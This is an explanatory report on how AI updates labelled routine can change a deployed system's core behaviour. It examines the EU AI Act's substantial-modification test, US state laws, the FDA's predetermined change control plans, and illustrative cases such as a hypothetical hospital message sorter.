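# Detecting substantive behaviour changes made through formal AI update procedures

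## Model updates and the reviews they pass through

After releasing an AI system, companies retrain the model, rewrite the instructions sent with each request, adjust filters and move traffic between versions, often many times a year. Most organisations have an approved procedure, called the update channel, for proposing, checking, authorising and releasing these changes. A new system usually gets a full review before release, and later changes usually get a lighter one. How light depends on the change classification, which is the decision that puts an update in a category such as "routine" or "substantial".

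People categorise updates by what they expect them to do, but an update that everyone calls routine can still alter a system's core behaviour, meaning the behaviour on which the last full review based its approval. The overseer (a regulator, an internal safety team, a hospital that buys the software) then holds an approval for a system that behaves differently from the one reviewed. To detect such a change, somebody has to compare the updated system with the baseline, the version that last passed a full review.

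Stopping updates would not solve the problem. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that a model left alone becomes less suited to a changing environment, and that telling users about every change would overwhelm them. They also note that people who work with a system learn over time when to trust it, and can keep relying on what they learned about the old version after the developer has replaced it.

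### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot or a medical sorting tool combines a model with many other components, and developers can change any of them. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes into layers in *Silent Updates*. At the model layer, developers alter the weights, which are the numbers set during training. They may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantize it (store the weights at lower precision so that it costs less to run).

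The system layer consists of everything the operator adds around the model's weights. It includes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions sent with the user's message, and safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers. A retrieval component looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Routing rules determine which model handles each request, and tool settings determine which outside programs the model may call. Abraham and Bucknall also include the computing budget for each answer and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Their surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API (the interface through which other software calls the model), as well as mid-session switches from one model to another.

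Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen at the system layer. Those changes can matter a great deal to users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about the company's coding product to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a caching change with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter. None of these changed the model's weights, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

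### From request to release

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to sort the messages patients send through its website into "urgent", "same day" and "routine", and nurses read the urgent ones first. The hospital's safety committee fully reviewed the first version and approved it largely because it caught messages describing dangerous symptoms. Every three months the vendor does what it calls a "routine data refresh", retraining the model on recent messages so that it recognises new drug names and new clinics.

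The update procedure starts with a request in which an engineer writes down what should change and why. The invented vendor labels the change at this stage, before any training, so the label describes an intention. Other procedures assign the label later. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. Minor changes may then need only targeted regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, whereas a change to core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system.

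Next, engineers build the change. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) distinguish between adapting a model with new weights and keeping the weights fixed while changing its configuration (the prompts, retrieval, tools or guardrails). They want organisations to give configuration files version numbers too, and to record who changed them and when.

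The next stage is testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a large company does this. For an update to a ChatGPT model, staff often test many minor adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. They run the candidate through fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experienced staff spend time talking to it. Staff then run safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. Finally, they run an A/B test, in which they give a small number of users the new version and compare the results.

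Some of OpenAI's checks apply only to certain candidates. The company examines "potentially frontier" models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and publishes reports on its safety testing for "big new launches". Whether these checks apply therefore depends on how someone classifies the model or launch.

After testing, a person or committee decides whether to release the update. Ojewale and colleagues say the organisation should record who authorised the release, for what use and on what conditions. Staff then usually release the update in stages, monitor its behaviour and make sure they can roll it back. Ojewale and colleagues say any later redeployment should have a documented reason, a new evaluation record and its own explicit approval.

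The developer mostly decides how a model update is classified. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes US rules for the largest developers as a mix of fixed reporting dates and company-defined triggers. Between those dates, the company judges which model changes warrant disclosure. Customers can also review updates themselves, and *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way to do this for software built on hosted language models. The customer writes down the behaviour it needs, groups its tests by type of risk, and holds back any update that misses a threshold. For a coding assistant, the thresholds might be a 95% pass rate on database code, valid formatting every time and no security violations. In the researchers' small trial, with 25 prompts, a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the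 next. That suggests the provider made an unannounced change, though answers to the same prompt also varied from run to run.

At the invented hospital, the refresh passes review. The vendor's report gives overall accuracy as 92%, up from 91%, and both versions mark 80 of 1,000 test messages as urgent. But 15 of the 80 messages the new version marks are ones the old version did not. The new version no longer marks messages from patients who report dizziness after a change of medicine, and instead marks messages from people asking about delayed appointments. During a crowded winter, the nurses had put the dizziness messages in the "same day" pile, and the vendor trained the new version on the nurses' decisions. The vendor drew the test messages from the same months, so the lost warnings counted as correct answers.

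### Why routine updates get lighter review

Not every update needs a full review. If the hospital's committee takes four months over a full review and the vendor refreshes the model every three, the committee would never catch up, and repairs would be delayed too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with US government agencies that use AI, similarly argues that full public procedure for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment".

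For some changes, a developer can show in advance that lighter review is safe. The argument depends on what the change can affect, and the amount of engineering involved hardly matters. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) works this out for AI systems that analyse data and decide whether to reject a hypothesis, where the error to control is a false rejection. A developer who changes only the report formatting must prove that every path to a decision still runs identical code on identical inputs. Adding a human veto requires no new evidence, because a veto can only turn a rejection into a deferral. Replacing the underlying model may also require no new evidence, provided the system still chooses among the same permitted analyses and reviewers have already validated the rule that covers any choice among them.

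Other proposals draw the line by type of change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report to a regulator on high-risk systems they use internally. A single new tool, a bug fix or an updated system prompt would not by itself bring an already assessed system into scope. This exemption is probably right most of the time. Anthropic's trouble with one line of a system prompt is a reason for some caution, although that line harmed coding quality, not safety.

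Lighter review for routine updates gives organisations an incentive to label updates as routine. A full review costs money, delays the release and may end in refusal, and the organisation that bears these burdens often chooses the label. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives a hypothetical case under the EU AI Act, in which a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's high-risk system takes on the original provider's duties. To avoid those duties, the company might steer the model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not really modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The incentive can also work without dishonesty, because an engineer with a deadline has reason to classify a borderline change as routine.

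### Honest mistakes, deliberate mislabelling and bypass

In an honest mislabelling, the people who choose the label believe it. The vendor in the hospital example thinks it has refreshed some vocabulary. Anthropic's prompt change is a similar real case, though the company's account mentions no formal label. Staff tested the new line for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it on April 16. When they later removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, they found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and they reverted the change on April 20. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt, which in effect moves all such changes to a heavier level of review. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is another example. The company had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but it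 made the model overly flattering.

A change is deliberately mislabelled when somebody knows that its description omits part of what it does. The clearest documented case concerns diesel cars, so it is only an analogy for AI. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that its engineers later added a check on the steering wheel's angle to identify tests more reliably, because the wheel does not turn in a laboratory test. Volkswagen added the check to existing cars through software updates during ordinary maintenance. Around 2014, its employees told regulators that the update was intended to improve the cars. The update was meant to reduce strain on the emissions hardware, which may have made this claim easier to believe, but the employees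 knew that it did so by making the software better at detecting tests.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two has happened. In October 2021 the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla why it had sent out an update to its Autopilot driving software without filing a recall notice, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). The update was meant to make the cars safer by helping them detect emergency lights in the dark, and the agency was already investigating a dozen crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The agency held that a manufacturer who fixes a safety defect over the internet must still file the notice, and it asked Tesla for its technical or legal basis if it did not intend to file. The letter did not establish that Tesla intended to avoid the rules.

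Bypass differs from mislabelling in that somebody changes the live system without going through the formal update procedure, as xAI reported of a change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in May 2025. There may be no label to check and no test report to reread, and the remedies are mostly security measures: restricting who can alter the live system, and checking that the running version is the approved one. A mislabelled update does have paperwork, which may be in perfect order. Comparing the system before and after the update can expose honest and deliberate mislabelling equally well, but it cannot show whether the mislabelling was deliberate. To establish that, an investigator needs records of what people knew when they chose the label.

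### Form and substance

An update's form is its label and the steps people followed to release it, and its substance is what the system now does. The contrast comes from tax law, where a leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory set up a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within a week. These steps matched the written terms for a tax-free "reorganization" but served only to pass the shares to her at a lower tax. The Court put her tax motive aside, judged the arrangement by "what actually occurred" and found no reorganization.

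An overseer who judges an update in the same way can check whether the label fits before asking whether anyone acted in bad faith, which helps because behaviour is usually easier to test than motive. The overseer must still decide how much change is too much, since almost any retraining alters some outputs. At the invented hospital, 30 of 1,000 test messages moved into or out of the urgent pile. Whether that is too much depends on what the committee wrote down when it approved the model. If it approved the model for catching dangerous symptoms, the missing dizziness messages show that the refresh was not routine. But the refresh passes if the committee required only that accuracy stay above 90%.

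## When EU and US law treats an update as a new system

Legislators need one test for updates that fits thousands of systems, and the European Union made a detailed attempt at one in its AI Act of 2024. The Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and many medical devices that use AI. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. If a later update counts as a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system and requires a new assessment.

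### The definition in the AI Act

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

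An overseer can answer the formal question of whether the provider foresaw the change by reading the assessment file, without running the model. The effect on compliance is a question of substance, so somebody has to find out what the updated system does. Intended purpose is closer to a question of form, because the EU AI Act defines it by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system's behaviour can therefore change a good deal while its intended purpose stays the same on paper.

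Because both conditions have to hold, a provider that can show it planned an update can argue that the update is not a substantial modification before anyone examines the system's behaviour. Much then depends on how specific the plan was. Suppose the invented hospital's message sorter is a high-risk system, and the vendor's first assessment mentioned quarterly retraining on recent messages. The vendor foresaw the retraining, but not that the model would stop marking messages as urgent when they reported dizziness after a change of medicine. Article 3(23) does not make clear whether the vendor had to foresee the retraining or the change in behaviour.

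A separate exemption is stricter on this point. Under the current text, in *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, changes to a high-risk system "and its performance" do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. A plan that mentions retraining but sets no limits on performance would not obviously qualify. (The US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans for medical devices rest on a similar idea.)

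The exemption covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Recital 128, an explanatory paragraph preceding the Act's articles, describes these as systems that automatically adapt how they function. A tool that adjusts itself to user feedback fits this description. The hospital's system, which the vendor's engineers retrain, fits it less well, and the vendor might rely on the general wording of Article 3(23) instead. That would be odd, because updates made by engineers would then face a looser rule than automatic ones.

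The recital also differs slightly from the article it explains. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, while Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. An engineer can apply the recital's wording before building anything, by looking at the type of change, but applying the article's wording probably requires testing the result. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, so the article should prevail where the two conflict.

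An update that counts as a substantial modification may still get no outside review. Under Article 43, providers of most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, must assess their own systems through "internal control", without a notified body (an independent organisation that governments designate to check products). The same company therefore decides whether its update needs a new assessment and carries out that assessment. Listed biometric systems can require a notified body, and existing product law determines the procedure for products such as medical devices.

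### The older test for physical products

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, where officials have long had to decide when a rebuilt machine is a new machine. The European Commission explains the concept in its "Blue Guide" of 2022. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper that Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, sets out the guide's three criteria:

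- The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

The AI Act has no exact counterpart to the Blue Guide's second criterion, under which a change that makes a product safer without creating a new hazard is not substantial. The Act's only test is whether a change affects compliance, and improvements can do that too. Read literally, the Act could require a new assessment for an unplanned update that made a recruitment tool fairer, though regulators will probably avoid that reading.

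The Blue Guide treats software updates and repairs as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance. It also lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects of the product that a modification does not affect. This makes a new assessment much cheaper than the first, which weakens the incentive to call a substantial change routine. Skipping tests this way works well for a machine with separable parts, but retraining a model can alter its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new data. The provider therefore cannot know which tests to skip until it has compared the two versions fairly broadly.

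### A recruitment tool and four smaller changes

Schnurr applies the definition to hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that has passed a conformity assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, kinds of data the model was not trained or validated on. The department also adds a feature that analyses video recordings from candidates and recommends whether they fit the job. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. If so, the retailer legally becomes the provider because it made them.

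Schnurr then considers four smaller changes to the same tool, and each is harder to classify.

The retailer might start using the tool for every job it advertises. The software would be unchanged, but it would affect many more people, and a model that ranks shop assistants sensibly may rank accountants badly. Schnurr thinks that a shift from one listed high-risk use to another can be presumed substantial, but recruiting for more kinds of job falls under the same listed use. The Act does not specify how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before it becomes a different purpose.

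Or the department might periodically retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the model's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. This case is most like the hospital's data refresh. An overseer would need results for each group to see the shift, since an average over all applicants could hide it.

Instead of retraining, a department could use the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The risk may change even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor could argue that it foresaw adjustments because it built the settings page, but it is unlikely to have tested every combination of settings.

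In the last change, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy. Schnurr's answer again depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a replacement, or whether the exemption for systems that keep learning covers it.

Lowering the cut-off takes a minute and could change who gets an interview more than a new model would. Whether a change counts as foreseen depends mostly on the content of the first assessment, which the provider writes. If the vendor had assessed the tool for ranking applicants to any retail job, with yearly retraining, adjustable weights and a replaceable underlying model, all four changes would have a good chance of counting as foreseen.

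Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for the provider. A broad first assessment costs more because the provider has to show that the system complies across a wider range of conditions. In return, the provider avoids later assessments, and its customers can adapt the product with less risk of becoming providers themselves. A narrow assessment leaves more of the later compliance work to whoever makes the changes.

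An assessment that covers many future versions of a system can still be demanding if it states how well each version must perform, for which groups, and on what tests. The danger is an assessment that allows a broad activity, such as "periodic retraining", without saying clearly what results are required. Schnurr reads the exemption for learning systems as requiring changes to stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. If that assessment sets no measurable limits, an overseer would have little to enforce.

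### An approved update that disturbs other systems

Another of Schnurr's hypothetical cases concerns a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. Before surgery, a risk model estimates the patient's chance of dying within 30 days or having a major complication. An anaesthesia system takes that estimate into account when suggesting drug doses. On the ward, an alarm system monitors patients for deterioration, using tight thresholds for those the risk model rated high-risk and looser ones for the rest to reduce false alarms. A fourth system uses the alarm system's output to help staff allocate beds and plan discharges.

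The vendor of the risk model then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in a change plan, so it probably does not count as a substantial modification. But the recalibration slightly changes what the risk scores mean. If some elderly patients move from high risk to low risk, the alarm system loosens its thresholds for them. The alarm system's own vendor never validated it on scores calibrated this way, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

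Every vendor could apply the legal test correctly here and find nothing to report, because the risk model improved within a plan and the other three products have not changed. Schnurr asks who should be responsible for the combined system but does not answer. The hospital is probably best placed to notice the problem, since only it sees all four systems working together, but it would have to test them as a chain after every update to any of them.

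### Proposed guidance on where to draw the line

Schnurr suggests that official guidance should start with criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance. The criteria are a new function that brings new or greater risks, a significant effect on how well the system does its job, and a significant effect on other required properties, such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Regulators would add numerical thresholds where possible. These are tests of substance because they concern what the system does after the update, but they leave open the hardest decision, which is what counts as "significant".

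The guidance would also list the places where risky changes occur:

| Where the change occurs | Schnurr's examples |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, distillation, new types of input, removal of learned information |
| System | New tools or data sources, software that lets the model act as an agent, system prompts that unlock new capabilities |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails, new safety thresholds |
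| Organisation | Changes to human oversight, to responsibility for monitoring, or to who controls the system |

The last row goes beyond the technical layers that Abraham and Bucknall describe. If a company cuts the number of trained reviewers checking a system's decisions from ten to one, the system may no longer meet the requirement for human oversight. Comparing two versions of the model would not reveal this, because its outputs are the same as before.

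A reviewer can use such a list to decide where to look, but a change in any row can be trivial or serious. Schnurr therefore wants examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as regulators already provide for medical device software, together with a flowchart. He also points to draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in much the same way. The criteria in the guidance are whether a software update introduces new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified. These criteria concern security, but the method of comparing an update with a written list of known risks would also apply to AI.

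Schnurr also warns against reading the definition so widely that companies stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. He suggests that routine changes should generally fall outside it, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in a narrow definition, are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents, and Schnurr acknowledges that a periodic check would add to companies' work.

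### Changes that escape the test

Article 3(23) does not cover some changes, because its test for substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems already on the market. A provider can decide that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for a human decision. If that is right, later updates cannot be substantial modifications of a high-risk system. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can request the document and overrule the provider's decision. But an update might lead the system to make the decision itself, and the overseer would then have to reopen the original classification to catch the change.

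The law is also unclear on live testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that one could describe an A/B test, such as those OpenAI runs, either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a provider of a high-risk system may need a new assessment before the test begins. The Act has a procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of participants, but an ordinary A/B test may meet none of these conditions.

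An original provider may also not know that someone has modified its system. Schnurr finds that the Act does not directly require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a company that sells API access to thousands of customers could hardly monitor them all. If the customer becomes the new provider, the original one must supply information and technical help for the new assessment, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Amendments adopted in 2026 made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

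### Postponed dates and older systems

Providers do not yet have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones these rules from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification.

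It did change the rule for older systems, where the classification of an update matters even more. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The European Union judges this by type and model, so once a company has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

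For a system assessed under the Act, classifying an update as routine avoids a repeat assessment. For an older system, the same label can keep the product outside the high-risk regime altogether. Article 3(23) defines a different phrase from "significant changes in their designs". One can compare drawings to see whether a machine's design has changed, but retraining may change only a model's weights and leave its architecture, code and purpose the same. A vendor could then argue that the design has not changed, and the amendment does not explain whether that argument would succeed.

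Official guidelines on substantial modification could settle some of this, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. They were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. But those guidelines, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), concern whether a system is high-risk.

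### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act. Its rules already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500 reports. But the high-risk test is hard to apply to these models. Schnurr explains that systems built as general assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is no definite baseline for judging a later version.

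A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines also give an indicative threshold, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That fixed threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

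This threshold is very high. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original developer trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a customer would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens uses about one 33,000th of that.

A company can calculate training compute before training begins, and two people who do the calculation should get similar answers. But compute is only loosely related to how much a model's behaviour changes. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in a late stage of training that uses a small part of the total compute, so someone who trains those refusals away would not need much either. A compute threshold also misses changes made outside the weights, such as writing a new system prompt, switching off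 a filter or connecting the model to a tool that can spend money, because these use no training compute. An update can also exceed the threshold without making the model any more dangerous, as might happen if a company used an enormous amount of compute to teach it several more languages.

The original provider faces no such threshold. Under the same guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a large body of text, and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The provider therefore cannot avoid its duties by calling an update a new model, and it must keep its documentation up to date throughout. But further training by the provider, however extensive, does not automatically create a new model that needs its own review from the start.

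For the most capable models, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and they promise to update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

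Of all the rules in this section, this one comes closest to protecting core behaviour. Its test is whether the reasons for the last approval still hold, and it covers changes at the system layer that a compute threshold misses. The company still decides whether it has reasonable grounds for an update. But the AI Office can check the new version against the written argument in the earlier report, which provides more information than a label such as "minor" would.

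### California and New York

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and the main rules for developers of the largest models come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the compute for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

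SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so in effect each company writes its own legal test. One company might use a rise in benchmark scores and another a new version name, and both could comply.

Under this arrangement, an overseer can still check whether a large developer follows its own framework. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to publish a new report after any significant gain in a model's cyberattack skills, an investigator can test two versions of the model and see whether the company kept its promise. A vague framework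 makes this much harder. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish transparency reports but need not publish a framework, so there may be no written criterion to hold them to.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, differed more from California's SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities, whether or not anyone had called a change substantial. It also counted some distilled models as frontier models because of the models they were distilled from, even if their own training used far less compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to SB 53. The amended text appears to adopt California's phrase about substantially modified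 models, again without defining it.

Neither state has adopted a test based on how an update affects people. One such test, proposed for US agencies, would treat an update as a "material model change" when it significantly alters outcomes, reasoning or affected populations. New York's law does create an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. If that office compares several companies' frameworks, it could at least notice when one company treats as routine a kind of change that its competitors report.

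## How the FDA approves changes to medical AI in advance

The EU AI Act exempts some changes that a provider determined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. The most developed model for such descriptions is from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. A manufacturer can describe future changes in its application, along with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the description, the manufacturer can later make those changes without asking again.

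### The ordinary rule for a changed device

Most AI-based devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective. A third route, De Novo, is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

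After 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change in the device's intended use. The rule for PMA devices is stricter because it omits the word "significantly". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to these devices generally require a supplement to the original application. Manufacturers document other changes in their own records and, for PMA devices, in periodic reports to the FDA.

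As under the AI Act, the company that makes a change is the first to judge how much it matters. A manufacturer that retrains every quarter must either make frequent submissions or argue repeatedly that nothing significant could have changed.

In December 2022, Congress added a section to the medical device law that lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's advice on writing these plans for AI devices. The FDA issued it in August 2025 to replace a December 2024 edition with the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary, describes the newer edition as having the same three-part plan, decision flowchart and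 six worked examples as the older one. The guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorised plan becomes part of the authorised device, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan can break the law.

### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a Description of Modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it, and specifies how the device should perform afterwards. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will apply the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. If hospitals will get different versions, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify this. The FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable:

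- better measured performance after retraining on the same type of data
- new sources of input, or limited new types of input, such as a patient's age
- use in a specific group within the population the device already serves

The description contains no test results, but it is useful to an overseer because the manufacturer wrote it before knowing how the retraining would turn out. Anyone with access to the description can therefore compare an update with it later.

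The second part, the Modification Protocol, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It explains how the manufacturer will collect new cases, determine the correct answer for each (the "reference standard"), and keep the test cases away from the engineers who train the model. Test cases should generally come from different sites than the training data. The protocol also identifies which parts of the model retraining may change and what will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data. It sets the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. Finally, it explains how the manufacturer will release updates, inform users and monitor the new version, and whether the old version can be restored.

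The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each updated device with both the original and the most recent version, and to check that functions outside the planned change have not deteriorated. If an update misses a pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An overseer should look closely at any retest, because the manufacturer itself decides why the update failed the first time.

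The protocol produces most of the evidence. One of its goals is for the manufacturer to generate the same information it would have sent to the FDA in a separate submission. The FDA approves the tests in advance, but the manufacturer keeps the results in its own files, so the FDA does not ordinarily see them before release.

Suppose the invented hospital's message sorter were a device with such a plan. The FDA asks manufacturers about the independence of their test data and any difference between the reference standard for an update and the one used for the original authorisation. A vendor that answered carefully would probably have needed a better standard than the nurses' decisions from that crowded winter, perhaps a panel of doctors. Someone would still have had to set a separate pass mark for messages about dangerous symptoms.

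The last part of a plan, the Impact Assessment, analyses the benefits and risks of the planned changes, including unintended bias. The manufacturer compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, explains how the tests address the risks, and considers how the changes interact and add up. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making any of the changes, so it consists of predictions. If an update later harms a group of patients in a way the assessment did not mention, an investigator can use the assessment as evidence that the manufacturer had not presented that risk to the FDA.

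### One change inside the plan and one outside it

In the two main steps of the FDA's flowchart, the manufacturer checks whether the plan's description includes the change, and then whether it made the change as the protocol requires. If both are true, it records the change and its analysis and can release the update. Otherwise the ordinary rule applies, and the manufacturer will probably need to make a new submission.

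One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, but if the original detected 90% of episodes and the margin were 3 percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show, allowing for statistical uncertainty, that the new version detects more than 87%. In the example, the retrained model passes this test and gives significantly fewer false alarms. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users and records the change, but does not need to make a new submission.

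In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same model on additional data. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate do not change. But the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's official uses. The plan did not mention prediction and had no method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs to make a new submission.

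In this scenario, the manufacturer reveals the change because it wants to make a new claim. The FDA does not discuss a manufacturer that keeps the old label, which could happen if the manufacturer never noticed the new ability. Alarms might then sound earlier than nurses expect, even though every test in the plan gave the same result as before. The ordinary rule would still apply if the change could significantly affect safety, but the planned tests would not detect the change.

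Three of the other devices show where the FDA draws the line:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity after retraining, and use with more X-ray machines | A new function that detects collapsed lungs |
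| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

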